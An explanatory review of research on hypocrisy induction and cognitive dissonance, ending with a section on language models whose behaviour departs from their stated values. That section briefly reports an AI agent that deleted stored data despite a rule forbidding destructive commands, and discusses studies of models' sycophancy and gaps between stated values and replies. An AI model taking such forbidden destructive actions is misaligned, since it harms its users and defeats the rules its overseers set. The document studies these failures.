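Trim and fill begins with a plot of each study's effect against its precision. Large studies should cluster near the average and small ones should scatter evenly on both sides, forming an upside-down funnel. If small studies with weak effects are missing, one side of the funnel is thin. The method removes the most extreme small studies from the fuller side, finds the new center, then restores the removed studies and adds a mirror image of each on the other side. A lower average after filling suggests that bias inflated the original average.

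The method can falsely suggest that studies are missing when small and large studies really do differ in their effects. Small experiments on hypocrisy often use long individual sessions in a laboratory, while large ones use brief messages. If the sessions work better, small studies will show larger effects even when every result has been published. The method is also harder to apply when nearly all the studies in a field are small, because the funnel plot then covers only a narrow range of study sizes.

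Selection models adjust the average effect for the chance that a study is published given its result. The analyst might assume, for instance, that significant results are always published and clearly nonsignificant ones only a third of the time, then calculate which average effect best fits the published results. With several hundred studies, the analyst can estimate those chances from the data. With only 19 or 38, it is safer to try a range of assumptions, from mild to severe bias, and check whether the effect remains. This tests how much bias the conclusion can withstand but doesn't measure the actual bias.

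The replicability index compares the share of studies that find significant results with the share expected from their estimated power. Experiments with 60% power should produce significant results about 60% of the time. If 90% are significant, the excess is 30 percentage points, and subtracting it from the estimated power gives an index of 30%. A low index suggests that more significant results were published than studies of that size should produce. If there were no effect and only significant results were published, the index would be about 22%.

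A large average effect across many studies does not guarantee that the effect is real. Moral licensing is the tendency of people who have done something good to feel free to behave worse afterwards, and it may explain why people who recalled their green habits in Bosone's experiment felt that they already did enough. Two meta-analyses, of 91 and 106 studies, put the licensing effect at d = 0.31 and 0.32. Two later sets of high-powered studies, with 801 and 1,274 participants, found no evidence of it. The estimated effect of hypocrisy induction on intention is larger, so it could be more inflated and still be above zero. A preregistered experiment, in which researchers publish their predictions and analysis before collecting data, would give stronger evidence than any correction to the existing estimates. To test behavior, it would need at least 100 people in each group.

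### What the reminder does by itself

The meta-analysis is also relevant to Aronson's claim that the change comes from combining the two steps. Priolo and colleagues concluded from the effect sizes that the reminder step alone can increase both intention and behavior. *Subjective Norm Rather Than Social Norm in the Induced-Hypocrisy Paradigm* (Mauduy and Mange, 2023), citing the same meta-analysis, reports that the advocacy step alone did not differ significantly from a control group.

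The figure of 0.75 for intention comes from comparisons with control groups, so it reflects the effect of the whole procedure, and part of that effect may be due to the reminder alone.

Supporters of a dissonance explanation can accept the result, since Dickerson's team had already suggested that either step alone might make people feel somewhat hypocritical. But a student who has only recalled her failures to recycle has been inconsistent without urging anyone else to recycle. If that is enough, the procedure works by reminding people that they fall short of their own standards, and the public speech that gave it its name is not necessary.

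The reminder step may change behavior simply because it asks people about that behavior. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour*, analyzed 116 tests of what happens when researchers ask people whether they intend or expect to do something. People who had answered such a question were somewhat more likely to act (d = 0.24), and the analysis gave little support to dissonance as the reason. The comparison is loose, because those questions concern the future and the reminder step concerns past failures. Still, a reminder that changes behavior by about 0.2 may have no more effect than any other question on the subject. Researchers could test this by giving one group the usual list of lapses and another a neutral question about the same behavior.

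Advocacy alone worked with the Paris shoppers and the Iowa homeowners, even though its average effect was not significant. Advocacy steps range from a signature to a filmed speech, and researchers later asked whether the stronger versions make a difference.

The result may appeal to campaigns with little money, because asking people a few questions about their lapses costs much less than recording videos. But people can more easily disown the principle if they haven't publicly committed to it.

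### Does hypocrisy feel uncomfortable?

Priolo and colleagues could not say whether the procedure causes the discomfort that is supposed to drive the process, because too few studies had measured it. Most researchers had inferred discomfort from the change in behavior, or from misattribution, as Fried and Aronson did.

*On the Characteristics of the Cognitive Dissonance State* (2020) reports a preregistered experiment with about 100 participants. The researchers asked people how pleasant, how aroused and how much in control they felt, and predicted that hypocrisy would make them feel less pleasant and more aroused.

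| Average rating | Hypocrisy | Control | 95% interval of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 1.98 | 2.19 | −0.65 to 0.23 |
| Arousal | 1.31 | 1.02 | −0.16 to 0.75 |
| Feeling in control | 1.19 | 1.45 | −0.68 to 0.16 |

Pleasure and arousal both differed in the predicted direction, but no single difference was significant, and the three differences tested together just missed significance (p = .06). Each difference is about 0.2 to 0.25 standard deviations. An experiment would need more than 250 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 standard deviations on one scale.

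Whether a study detects discomfort may also depend on the questions used. Bosone and colleagues found a clear rise in negative emotions when they asked people specifically whether they felt uncomfortable, embarrassed, bothered or anxious. A general scale of pleasure may miss such specific feelings. But intentions did not rise along with discomfort in their study, so a useful test would measure discomfort and behavior in the same people and check whether those who feel worse change more.

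### How long the change lasts

The National Elf Service, summing up the 2013 review, called for studies that follow people for longer. Mauduy and Mange did this with 191 ninth-grade students at two schools in Normandy, but tracked only their intentions. Some students listed arguments about why society disapproves of bullying, and others about why teachers and school staff do. They then anonymously answered questions about six ways they had stood by while bullying happened. Finally, these students and a control group, which had done neither task, answered questions about how they would react if they saw someone being bullied.

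Immediately afterwards, the group that had considered the adults' disapproval scored about 0.55 standard deviations above the control group. A month later the gap was about 0.33 standard deviations and still significant (p = .04). The decline may be due to chance, since the effect did not differ significantly between the two dates. The more usual version, about society's disapproval, gave only a small advantage in willingness to help the victim: 0.18 points on a five-point scale immediately afterwards and 0.10 points after a month.

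The researchers assigned whole classes rather than individual students, and there were only eight classes, two of them in the control group. One class with an unusually kind atmosphere or a recent bullying incident could shift the result. The researchers checked for differences between classes and found no need to adjust for them, but a check on only eight classes could easily miss real differences. They also did not observe whether the students later helped a victim.

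A more recent review, Hagerman and Choo-Kang's *A Systematic Review of Cognitive Dissonance-Based Interventions for Health Behavior* (2026), covers behavior. It found 21 studies, most often about exercise, condom use, drinking, safe driving or precautions against COVID-19, and 16 of them (76%) reported a benefit for behavior at a follow-up. That result is more encouraging than the condom studies, where only Eitel and Friend found a significant change in later behavior. But the review includes induced compliance as well as hypocrisy induction, most of the studies relied on self-reports, and 76% is again a count of successes rather than an effect size. If the typical study had 30 people per group and the true effect were 0.4, only about a third of the studies should have found a significant benefit. Either the studies were larger, the effects were stronger, or some of the successes were partly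 due to selective reporting by researchers or flattering self-reports by participants.

Long follow-ups also need larger samples at the start. Eitel and Friend lost more than a third of their students within two months, and Starosta lost almost half of hers within three. Suppose an effect of 0.4 shrinks to 0.33 after a month, and half the participants drop out. The researchers would need about 145 people per group at the end, and so about 290 at the start, nearly three times the number needed to test the effect on the day of the session.

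## Disputes over the explanation: the advocacy step, social norms and a failed dissonance replication (2016 onward)

For about 25 years, the leading explanation of why hypocrisy induction works was Aronson's, that people change their behavior because hypocrisy conflicts with their picture of themselves as honest. From 2016, researchers working mainly in France developed another explanation, that people change because they notice they have departed from a social norm. In 2024, a replication in 39 laboratories failed to reproduce a standard result of induced compliance, the older procedure that Aronson had adapted. The failure raised doubts about dissonance research in general, including some experiments that psychologists had used to explain hypocrisy induction.

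### Departing from a norm

Psychologists distinguish injunctive norms (what most people approve of) from descriptive norms (what most people do). The two can differ widely. For example, nearly all of Bickman's respondents approved of picking up litter, but almost none picked any up.

In 2017, Liégeois and colleagues used social norms to explain hypocrisy induction. According to *When combining injunctive and descriptive norms strengthens the hypocrisy effect*, which builds on their approach, the advocacy step brings a norm to mind, the reminder step brings to mind behavior that departs from it, and people change to close the gap, whether or not they think less of themselves. The more easily the norm comes to mind, the larger the gap should seem and the more people should change.

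Devine and colleagues had studied a similar gap in 1991, in research on prejudice. They asked people how they should behave toward a member of another group, and then how they actually would. Later studies found that people who noticed a difference felt guilty, but few showed that they then discriminated less.

In most experiments on hypocrisy, the self-consistency account and the norm account predict the same result, because people advocate something that nearly everyone approves of. Their predictions should differ when the cause is unpopular. Suppose a vegetarian who lives among meat eaters urges them to give up meat, then remembers eating a hamburger last week. The self-consistency account predicts that she will feel like a hypocrite and avoid meat, while the norm account predicts little change, because most people around her eat meat and approve of it. Defenders of the norm account could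 answer that she cares about the norms of other vegetarians, or that people everywhere disapprove of hypocrites. But the second answer treats failing to practice what one preaches as breaking a norm, which makes the two accounts almost impossible to tell apart.

The opposite case is someone who knows the norm and remembers breaking it, but has not urged anyone to follow it. Priolo, Milhabet and colleagues (2016), in *Encouraging ecological behaviour through induced hypocrisy and inconsistency*, compared the usual procedure with versions in which people saw an injunctive or a descriptive norm and then recalled breaking it, and also included five comparison groups. People who saw the injunctive norm and recalled their lapses felt more discomfort, were more likely to donate to an environmental organization and gave more money. The usual procedure had similar effects.

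This suggests that people don't need to make a speech if they already know what others approve of. It may also help explain why Bosone's participants did not form stronger intentions. They read that individuals were responsible for their emissions, not that other people approve of cutting them. However, the two experiments also differed in other ways, including the outcome they measured.

The donations do not rule out Aronson's account. Someone who realizes she has done something most people disapprove of may well think less of herself, and the increase in discomfort fits either explanation. The evidence on descriptive norms is less clear. In summarizing their results, Priolo and colleagues credit only the injunctive norm, but the 2022 article by Priolo, Maxime Mauduy and two others describes both norms as effective.

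### What other students approve of and what they do

*When combining injunctive and descriptive norms strengthens the hypocrisy effect* describes a preregistered experiment that tested the two norms separately and together. The participants were 80 white students in France, 20 in each of four groups.

Three of the groups saw charts from a made-up survey of students at their own university. The descriptive-norm group's charts showed that more than 80% of students had divided housing and education benefits equally between French people of French and foreign origin. The injunctive-norm group's charts showed that 89% thought it wrong to favor people of French origin for housing, and 82% thought it wrong for education benefits. The third group saw one chart of each kind. All three groups then described times when they had criticized, avoided, kept their distance from, stared at or been wary of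 a foreign person, including when and where. The control group went through neither step.

The researchers first asked the students how many hours, up to four, they were willing to spend handing out flyers for an antidiscrimination organization. The students then played Cyberball, a computer game in which they tossed a ball to three other players, one Black and two white. They thought the others were students at their university, but the computer controlled all three.

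| Group | Minutes volunteered | Share of tosses to the Black player | Tosses to white players before including the Black player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither step | 10.5 | 29.8% | 1.20 |
| Descriptive norm and reminder | 30.0 | 29.2% | 1.10 |
| Injunctive norm and reminder | 25.5 | 31.3% | 1.05 |
| Both norms and reminder | 45.0 | 32.4% | 0.80 |

The researchers predicted that the control group would change least, the group with both norms would change most, and the other two groups would fall in between. The results fit this prediction for volunteering, for how soon students included the Black player, and for hesitation, measured as the extra time students took before throwing to the Black player rather than a white one. This extra time was about 1.2 seconds shorter in the group with both norms than in the control group. The hesitation result is the most unusual finding because most studies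 of hypocrisy induction measure behavior that people choose consciously, and people have little deliberate control over such short delays.

The share of tosses to the Black player did not differ significantly. The control group was already close to the fair share of one third, so there was little room for improvement. The researchers also suspected that the question about volunteering had reminded everyone of the norm before the game began.

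The experiment gives weaker evidence that two norms work better than one. To test their prediction, the researchers gave the four averages weights of −1, 0, 0 and +1, then added them up. For volunteering this gives

(−1 × 10.5) + (0 × 30) + (0 × 25.5) + (1 × 45) = 34.5 minutes

The single-norm groups have a weight of zero, so the result is the difference between the group with both norms and the control group. It shows that the full treatment worked better than nothing (d is about 1.0), but not that a second norm added anything. Students who saw both norms volunteered 15 minutes more than those who saw only the descriptive norm (95% confidence interval roughly −12 to +42 minutes) and 19.5 minutes more than those who saw only the injunctive norm (roughly −6 to +45). The researchers also found no significant departures from the predicted pattern, but with 20 students per group they could have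 missed large ones.

They argued that the results fit the norm account better than Aronson's. People build injunctive norms into their view of themselves more than descriptive ones, so if a threat to the self drives the change, the injunctive norm should have had more effect and the descriptive norm should have added little to it. Instead, the descriptive norm had at least as much effect on volunteering, though its advantage was only 4.5 minutes and individual students typically varied by about 40. The injunctive norm did better on the share of tosses.

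Aronson's account can also explain why both norms together might work best. A student who has treated foreigners badly can tell himself that everyone does it, until he learns that more than 80% of his fellow students do not. McKimmie and colleagues had found that people changed their attitudes more when they believed other members of their group had not been hypocrites. So a descriptive norm may work by taking away an excuse and making the lapse more damaging to the student's view of himself.

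The control group also skipped the reminder, so the experiment doesn't directly show what the norms contributed. A rough estimate is possible if the effects simply add up. The descriptive-norm group volunteered 19.5 minutes more than the control group, and the injunctive-norm group 15 minutes more. Each of these gains includes the effect of the reminder. The gain of 34.5 minutes in the group with both norms includes it only once. The effect of the reminder alone is therefore

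19.5 + 15 − 34.5 = 0 minutes

On this estimate, the norms produced the whole effect and the reminder added nothing. But the 95% interval runs from about 33 minutes less volunteering to 33 minutes more, so the reminder could have had a substantial effect. A fifth group that only recalled its lapses would have been a better test of the reminder. The researchers proposed testing whether a weaker norm would reduce the effect.

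### Teachers' approval and society's approval

Mauduy and Mange's bullying experiment compared society's disapproval with a subjective norm, which is what people think those who matter to them expect of them. The subjective norm came from teachers and school staff, and it raised students' intentions to defend victims more than society's disapproval did.

The norm account could explain this result if teachers' views come to mind more easily than society's or matter more to students. But disappointing a teacher may also hurt a student's self-image more, so the result doesn't favor either explanation. The experiment is more useful for deciding what to say in an antibullying program.

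Another school experiment divided 101 seventh and eighth graders into a hypocrisy group, a group that planned how to respond to bullying, and a control group. Both methods increased students' plans to defend victims, and three months later both groups reported having defended victims more often. By then the effect was stronger in the hypocrisy group. This is one of the longer follow-ups in the field, but it relied on self-reports, and if the groups were equal in size, each had only about 34 students.

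### Strong and weak advocacy

Participants have much less to do in the experiments with charts than when they give a filmed speech. If seeing a norm is enough to change behavior, campaigns could skip recording videos. If recalling lapses is enough, as the 2019 meta-analysis suggested, they could leave out the advocacy step.

In *Does the First Step of the Induced-Hypocrisy Paradigm Really Matter?*, Mauduy, Priolo and colleagues (2024) compared 16 earlier experiments in which the first step made the standard of behavior very prominent with 19 in which it did so only weakly. When the standard was very prominent, people who went through both steps changed moderately more than people in control groups and people who had only recalled their lapses. When it was less prominent, these differences were weak or not significant.

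The comparison with the reminder-only groups is more informative. When researchers randomly assign people to both steps or to the reminder alone, any average difference beyond chance comes from the first step. The studies with a strong first step are therefore evidence that it adds to the effect, contrary to what the earlier meta-analysis seemed to imply. That analysis combined strong and weak versions of that step, which may have hidden the effect of the strong ones.

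The comparison between strong and weak versions is less secure, because nobody assigned studies to one or the other at random. Researchers who use a strong first step may also run longer sessions, choose easier behaviors or measure the outcome sooner. Suppose that the procedure has an effect of 0.6 in the laboratory and 0.2 in the field, and that the strength of the first step makes no difference. If 12 of the 16 strong studies took place in a laboratory, their average effect would be

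(12 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.2) / 16 = 0.50

If only 4 of the 19 weak studies did, their average would be

(4 × 0.6 + 15 × 0.2) / 19 ≈ 0.28

The strong first step would look almost twice as effective, even though only the setting mattered. Researchers can adjust for differences they know about, but 35 studies are too few to adjust for many at once. An experiment that randomly assigned people to a strong or a weak first step, with everything else the same, would be a more reliable test.

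Such an experiment would still not distinguish between the two explanations. Filming a speech makes the norm easier to recall, as the norm account requires, but it also makes the speech harder for the speaker to disown, which should increase the threat to her self-image. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having some people deliver a speech that somebody else wrote while others only watch it. Both groups would hear the same norm, but only the speakers would have advocated it.

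### The replication in 39 laboratories

While these researchers debated what people find dissonant about hypocrisy, others were checking the older finding from dissonance research that induced compliance changes people's attitudes more if they feel free to refuse.

*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 4,898 students in 19 countries. The team included Stone, Fointiat, Priolo and Mauduy, who are known for their work on hypocrisy induction. They based the design on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, in which students wrote in favor of banning alcohol on campus. That experiment had only 10 students per group but found a very large effect of free choice (d = 2.40).

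Most of the laboratories in the replication used a rise in tuition fees as the topic instead of an alcohol ban. Students rated the idea, along with several other proposals, at least a week before the experiment. In the laboratory, they read that a university committee wanted arguments in favor of the increase. The experimenter simply told some of them to begin, but reminded others that writing was completely up to them, asked whether they were willing and had them sign a form. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other topics for the committee to look into. Everyone had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs, then rated the fee increase again.

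The main analyses cover 3,822 students, or 2,724 for changes since the first rating.

| Average | Free to refuse, wrote in favor | Told to write in favor | Free to refuse, wrote about other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change since the first rating | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt uncomfortable while writing (1–5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
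| Felt conflicted while writing (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

The reminder made students feel freer, but any effect of free choice on their opinions under these conditions was very small. The difference between the free group and the group without a choice was d = −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04) for support after the essay and d = 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.11) for the change since the first rating. Results did not differ significantly between laboratories.

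Students who wrote in favor of the increase became more favorable toward it than those who wrote about other topics (d = 0.26 for attitudes afterwards, 0.31 for the change in attitude). Their average was still 2.6 on a nine-point scale, so most remained opposed.

Vaidis and colleagues also avoided a weakness of Festinger and Carlsmith's study, which had excluded some students who did not go along with the request. They included such students in their main analysis and reached the same conclusions when they repeated it without them.

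In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers said that the effect of writing the essay tends to support the core of the theory. It fits Festinger's original version, in which inconsistency is enough to cause dissonance. But the students may also have persuaded themselves by thinking of good arguments, which the group that wrote about other topics had no reason to do. Vaidis and colleagues acknowledged this possibility but noted that self-persuasion does not require discomfort, and the students who wrote in favor of the policy felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than those who did not.

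However, the discomfort does not seem to explain the change. If it did, students who felt worse should have changed more, but among those who had freely written in favor of the policy, students who reported more discomfort or conflict supported it less afterwards. Perhaps the strongest opponents found the essay most unpleasant and were also the hardest to persuade. The researchers also asked about feelings only after asking for opinions, so students who had changed their minds may have remembered the writing as less unpleasant.

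### Objections and a reply

The journal published several commentaries, which Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) answered in *When Replication Fails*. Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones objected that the students without a choice had not really felt forced. These students rated their freedom to decline at 4.44, near the middle of the scale, and may have felt enough dissonance to change as much as the others.

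Sleegers and colleagues agreed that this rating was higher than usual. But they found nine earlier studies with even higher ratings, whose authors had all interpreted their results as support for dissonance theory. They added that psychologists have never agreed on how little freedom people must feel before dissonance disappears. A weakness of this reply is that it relies on small studies of the kind they consider unreliable. If those results were partly due to chance, they do not show that the effect can appear when the comparison group feels fairly free.

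Pauer and colleagues reanalyzed the data by how free the students said they felt, instead of by what the experimenter had told them. In *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* (2024), they report that students who had written in favor of the policy moved toward it only if they felt they had a lot of choice. They suggest that the laboratory setting and changes over time might explain the failed replication. Consent forms, for example, now emphasize people's freedom to withdraw more than they did in the 1980s.

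The reanalysis shows that feeling free is correlated with attitude change, but not that it causes the change. Sleegers and colleagues pointed out that a student who strongly opposes higher fees may feel less free when arguing for them and may also be less likely to change her mind. People who generally feel in control of their lives may also be more willing to revise their opinions. Pauer and colleagues also found that among students who had written about other topics, those who felt freer changed less, which dissonance theory doesn't obviously predict.

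The Harmon-Joneses also raised practical objections. Students might have blamed their discomfort on the pandemic or on a nervous experimenter, the essays might have been too long, and an unrelated opening task might have made the subject seem less important. Sleegers and colleagues replied that if students had blamed the pandemic, writing the essay should not have changed their opinions either. They doubted that nervousness in one training video could explain results from 39 laboratories. They also argued that if a short unrelated task can eliminate dissonance, dissonance should hardly ever occur in everyday life, because people are nearly always in the middle of something.

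In another commentary, Cyrus-Lai, Tierney and Uhlmann gave the replication team some support. They cited evidence that the results of failed replications usually vary little from place to place and that researchers with stronger publication records are no better at reproducing an effect.

Sleegers and colleagues had tested only one procedure, so they did not conclude that dissonance theory was false, but they criticized the evidence for it more broadly. They collected 104 studies of induced compliance that used essays and varied people's freedom to refuse. Apart from their own, these studies had a median of 13.5 participants per group, none averaged more than 70 per group, and none was preregistered. They calculated that a study would need 86 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting even an effect of 0.43, which they consider an inflated estimate of the typical effect in social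 psychology.

### Consequences for hypocrisy induction

The replication does not contradict the main experiments on hypocrisy induction. Nobody in the condom or shower experiments argued for something they opposed, and the researchers did not compare people who felt free to speak with people who felt forced. The researchers also wanted to change behavior rather than opinions, and a swimmer could take a shorter shower without changing her attitude toward saving water.

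The 2 × 2 design also controls better for self-persuasion. Students who make a speech about condoms may convince themselves with their own arguments, whether or not they also recall their lapses. If those who recall their lapses change more than the advocacy-only group, the arguments alone cannot explain the difference.

The replication does weaken the evidence for why hypocrisy induction works. The table by Sleegers and colleagues includes several of the experiments behind psychologists' explanations. Zanna and Cooper's experiment with the inert pill had only 10 students per group, as did Cooper, Zanna and Taves's experiment with a sedative or a stimulant. Scher and Cooper's experiment on unwanted consequences had about 13 per group, and Blanton and colleagues' experiment, which praised students' compassion, had about 15. Fried and Aronson's recycling experiment used misattribution directly,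 so it does not depend on these results, but it was a single study.

The effect of the hypocrite's free choice in Focella and colleagues' sunscreen research resembles the failed result more closely than other hypocrisy findings do, but it came from only 64 participants. Free choice had no effect among the thousands of participants in the failed replication, so the sunscreen finding needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it.

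The replication also shows how much a meta-analysis can overestimate an effect. Vaidis and colleagues cite two meta-analyses of induced compliance with average effects of 0.81 and 0.51. Their experiment found almost no effect of free choice, and an effect of about 0.3 when they compared the essay with an unrelated one. The estimated effect of hypocrisy induction on intentions, 0.75, also comes mostly from small studies. It could shrink just as much in a large preregistered test, although one procedure's failure doesn't show that another will fail.

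Sleegers and colleagues also warned that dissonance theory risks becoming impossible to disprove, because people can reduce dissonance in so many ways. If attitudes do not change, a researcher can say participants blamed their discomfort on something else or decided the issue was unimportant. The same applies to hypocrisy induction. When the Paris shoppers kept taking plastic bags, the researchers suggested that they had justified their behavior on the way to the checkout. That may be true, but the researchers had not predicted it. For a convincing test, researchers would need to predict who will change their behavior and who will justify not changing it, then measure both.

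It would also need many more participants than usual, about 3,100 to detect an interaction of 0.2 standard deviations between the two steps. The 39 laboratories had more than that even after exclusions, so a collaboration of similar size could test whether the combination of steps matters. Recent experiments on hypocrisy induction are much smaller. One series of five averaged about 155 participants per experiment (774 in total). A 2 × 2 experiment of that size, with about 39 people in each group, would have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction only if it were about 0.9 standard deviations or larger.

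## Language models whose actions depart from their stated values (2025–2026)

Developers train a large language model to predict text, then train it further to work as an assistant. The model can describe its values and also give advice or carry out tasks, so researchers can compare its stated values with its behavior. According to *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026), models rate themselves highly on traits such as kindness and care, yet many of their failures in use involve those same traits. The paper also mentions an agent, a model that can act on a computer, that deleted a volume of stored data despite a rule never to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

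If models have a gap of this kind, hypocrisy induction might narrow it. The simplest way to try would be prompting, which changes the model's context (the text it can draw on while answering, including its own earlier replies) but not the model itself. Both the advocacy and the reminder would therefore have to be in the context.

### Measuring the gap

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, measured the value–action gap, the difference between the values a model states and the values its actions express. They collected 4,941 situations in which a person wants advice, and removed any explicit mention of values. For each situation the model did three things:

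- It stated whether advice to this person should encourage (+1), discourage (−1) or stay neutral (0) toward each of ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence.
- It wrote a reply to the person immediately.
- It wrote another reply after four steps of written reasoning.

Two other models then scored the values in the replies on the same scale. A value that a reply did not address counted as neutral. The researchers compared the stated and expressed scores using macro-F1, which measures how well the two sets match on each of the three labels and averages the results into a score from 0 to 1. The table covers 500 of the situations.

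| Model | Immediate reply | Reply after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

All four models did better than chance but far from perfectly. Reasoning before replying significantly reduced agreement in three of them and significantly increased it in Gemini 3 Flash. Rakshit and colleagues call the failure pseudo-deliberation, in which a model invokes a principle in its reasoning but doesn't follow it in its reply. For example, GPT-4o often brought up achievement, power and stimulation in its reasoning but left them out of its final reply. It kept security and universalism more often. The researchers suspect that training for safe and socially acceptable answers filters out the more self-interested values.

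A score of 0.45 may suggest that a model goes against its own values more than half the time, but a reply can score that low merely by leaving things out. In an invented example, a model states that its advice should encourage five values, discourage one and stay neutral on four. Its reply encourages three of the five and touches on nothing else. The match is 0.75 for "encourage", 0.73 for "neutral" and 0 for "discourage", which gives

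(0.75 + 0.73 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.49

This reply contradicts none of the stated values. A second measure in the study adds up the steps between stated and expressed scores over the ten values and divides by 20, the largest possible total. GPT-4o averaged 0.1685 for immediate replies and 0.1785 after reasoning, or about 3.4 and 3.6 steps. The invented reply differs by 3 steps, so much of the gap could consist of omissions. Failing to mention a value such as achievement is hardly hypocrisy. Scoring errors also lower the agreement between stated and expressed values, because the scoring models sometimes disagreed with human annotators.

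### Correcting the reply or the reasoning

Rakshit and colleagues then tried two ways of narrowing the gap between GPT-4o's stated values and its replies. In the first, a group of cooperating models listed the values in a finished reply, compared them with the stated values, and rewrote the reply to fit. One round of rewriting raised agreement from 0.451 to 0.539, and allowing a second raised it to 0.577. In the second, the models corrected the reasoning and generated a new reply from it. This hardly improved agreement, which was 0.432 before the repair, 0.431 after one round and 0.444 after two.

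Part of rewriting's advantage in the automatic scores comes from the method itself, which keeps a new version only if it scores at least as well as the best so far, using much the same scoring as the final evaluation. Human raters, a more independent check, preferred the rewritten replies to the originals in 65–68% of comparisons, excluding ties, and preferred the replies from repaired reasoning to the originals in 57–60%. Rewriting still came out ahead, but by a smaller margin than in the automatic scores.

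Comparing a reply with GPT-4o's stated values is the closest this research comes to a reminder step. But models other than GPT-4o find the mismatch, plan the correction and check the result. The researchers also improved the same reply that had fallen short, and did not test whether GPT-4o's next reply, to a different person, came closer to its stated values.

### When a model's self-description predicts what it does

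In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models two questionnaires about themselves and then tested their behavior. The models included Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. One questionnaire measured broad personality traits. The other asked about attitudes and intentions toward the exact behavior being tested, which predict what people do much better than broad traits.

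The personality questionnaire predicted almost none of the models' behavior. The specific questionnaire did predict behavior, but for some tasks only when the model's answers were still in its context. The table shows the average correlation between what the models reported and what they did.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty (confidence that matches accuracy) | 0.67 | 0.53 |
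| Sycophancy (giving in to social pressure) | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Excluding implicit bias, the correlation between questionnaire answers and task behavior averaged about 0.40 when both were in the same conversation, similar to the link between intentions and behavior in people. On implicit bias, a stronger stated intention to avoid stereotypes went with *more* stereotyped answers. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation overall when the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations.

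The results for sycophancy show why the correlation can disappear. The models' answers about it were fairly stable from one conversation to the next (0.59), but their behavior was not (−0.02). Kocielnik and colleagues concluded that the questionnaire itself had steered the behavior, since models that have to evaluate a policy tend to adopt it. A model's statement therefore works a little like the advocacy step, but only while the text remains in the context, whereas a swimmer who has signed a flyer still remembers it in the shower. Giving the models a detailed persona made their self-descriptions more consistent, but not their behavior.

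These results may not hold for current models. Most of the detailed results on the value–action gap come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and developers have since released more capable ones. Gemini 3 Flash, the only one of the four models whose agreement improved with reasoning, was also the newest.

### GPT-4o and the Putin essays

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) adapted induced compliance to GPT-4o to test whether a model changes its stated attitudes after acting. They had it write a favorable or a critical essay about Vladimir Putin, or an unrelated essay about the normal distribution. They then announced a separate task, told it to rely on its broad knowledge instead of the essay, and asked four questions about Putin's leadership. In 150 conversations, its ratings moved strongly in the direction of the essay it had written.

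In this first study, the researchers told GPT-4o that it could choose which kind of essay about Putin to write, but that one kind would be more useful to them. The second study used 900 conversations to test whether that apparent choice mattered. In half of them, the researchers offered the choice again, and in the other half they demanded a particular essay. The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations from the overall mean.

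| Essay | No choice | Apparent choice |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Unrelated | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Critical | −0.91 | −1.08 |

Compared with the unrelated essay, the favorable essay raised the ratings by 0.95 without apparent choice and by 1.24 with it. The critical essay lowered them by 0.81 without apparent choice and by 1.09 with it. Apparent choice made the shift about a third larger in both directions, but most of the shift occurred without it.

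Lehr and colleagues call their effects enormous by human standards, with a d of 4.2 between the favorable and critical essays under apparent choice. That comparison is misleading because the 900 conversations are repeated samples from one model, which probably vary less than 900 people would. Since d is the difference in means divided by the spread, less variation gives a larger d.

### Dissonance or imitation

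The simplest explanation for the shift is that a model predicts text from the text before it, and a conversation that has just praised Putin is likely to continue favorably. Lehr and colleagues accept that this may account for part of the shift, but argue that it cannot explain why choice made a difference. They also considered whether the shift was larger with choice because GPT-4o had written better essays. They had Claude 3.5 rate the essays, and adjusting for quality did not noticeably reduce the effect. They concluded that GPT-4o has a functional analog of a human self, but added that this is probably a kind of mimicry and not a sign of consciousness.

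Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, reran the first study three times. The ratings followed the essay's slant whether GPT-4o wrote the essay or the user supplied it. A person who reads somebody else's essay has done nothing inconsistent, so dissonance is not needed to explain the basic shift. But the experiments did not vary whether GPT-4o had a choice, so they leave the effect of choice unexplained. Cummins and colleagues attribute that effect to models' general sensitivity to wording, which is plausible, since an order and an invitation differ in more than the freedom they offer.

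In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues objected that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, and they offered new data that they said invalidated the critics' evidence. Neither side thinks that GPT-4o feels uncomfortable, but they disagree about whether the effect of choice reflects something specifically human.

The largest test in people, the 2024 replication in 39 laboratories, found almost no effect of free choice on students' attitudes. GPT-4o thus behaved more like the people psychologists describe than like those students. Imitation of text about people would explain this, because decades of books and articles report that free choice increases attitude change. Researchers could test this explanation by telling GPT-4o that someone else wrote the essay and varying whether that writer had a free choice. If its ratings shifted more when the writer had chosen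 freely, GPT-4o's own supposed choice would not be the cause.

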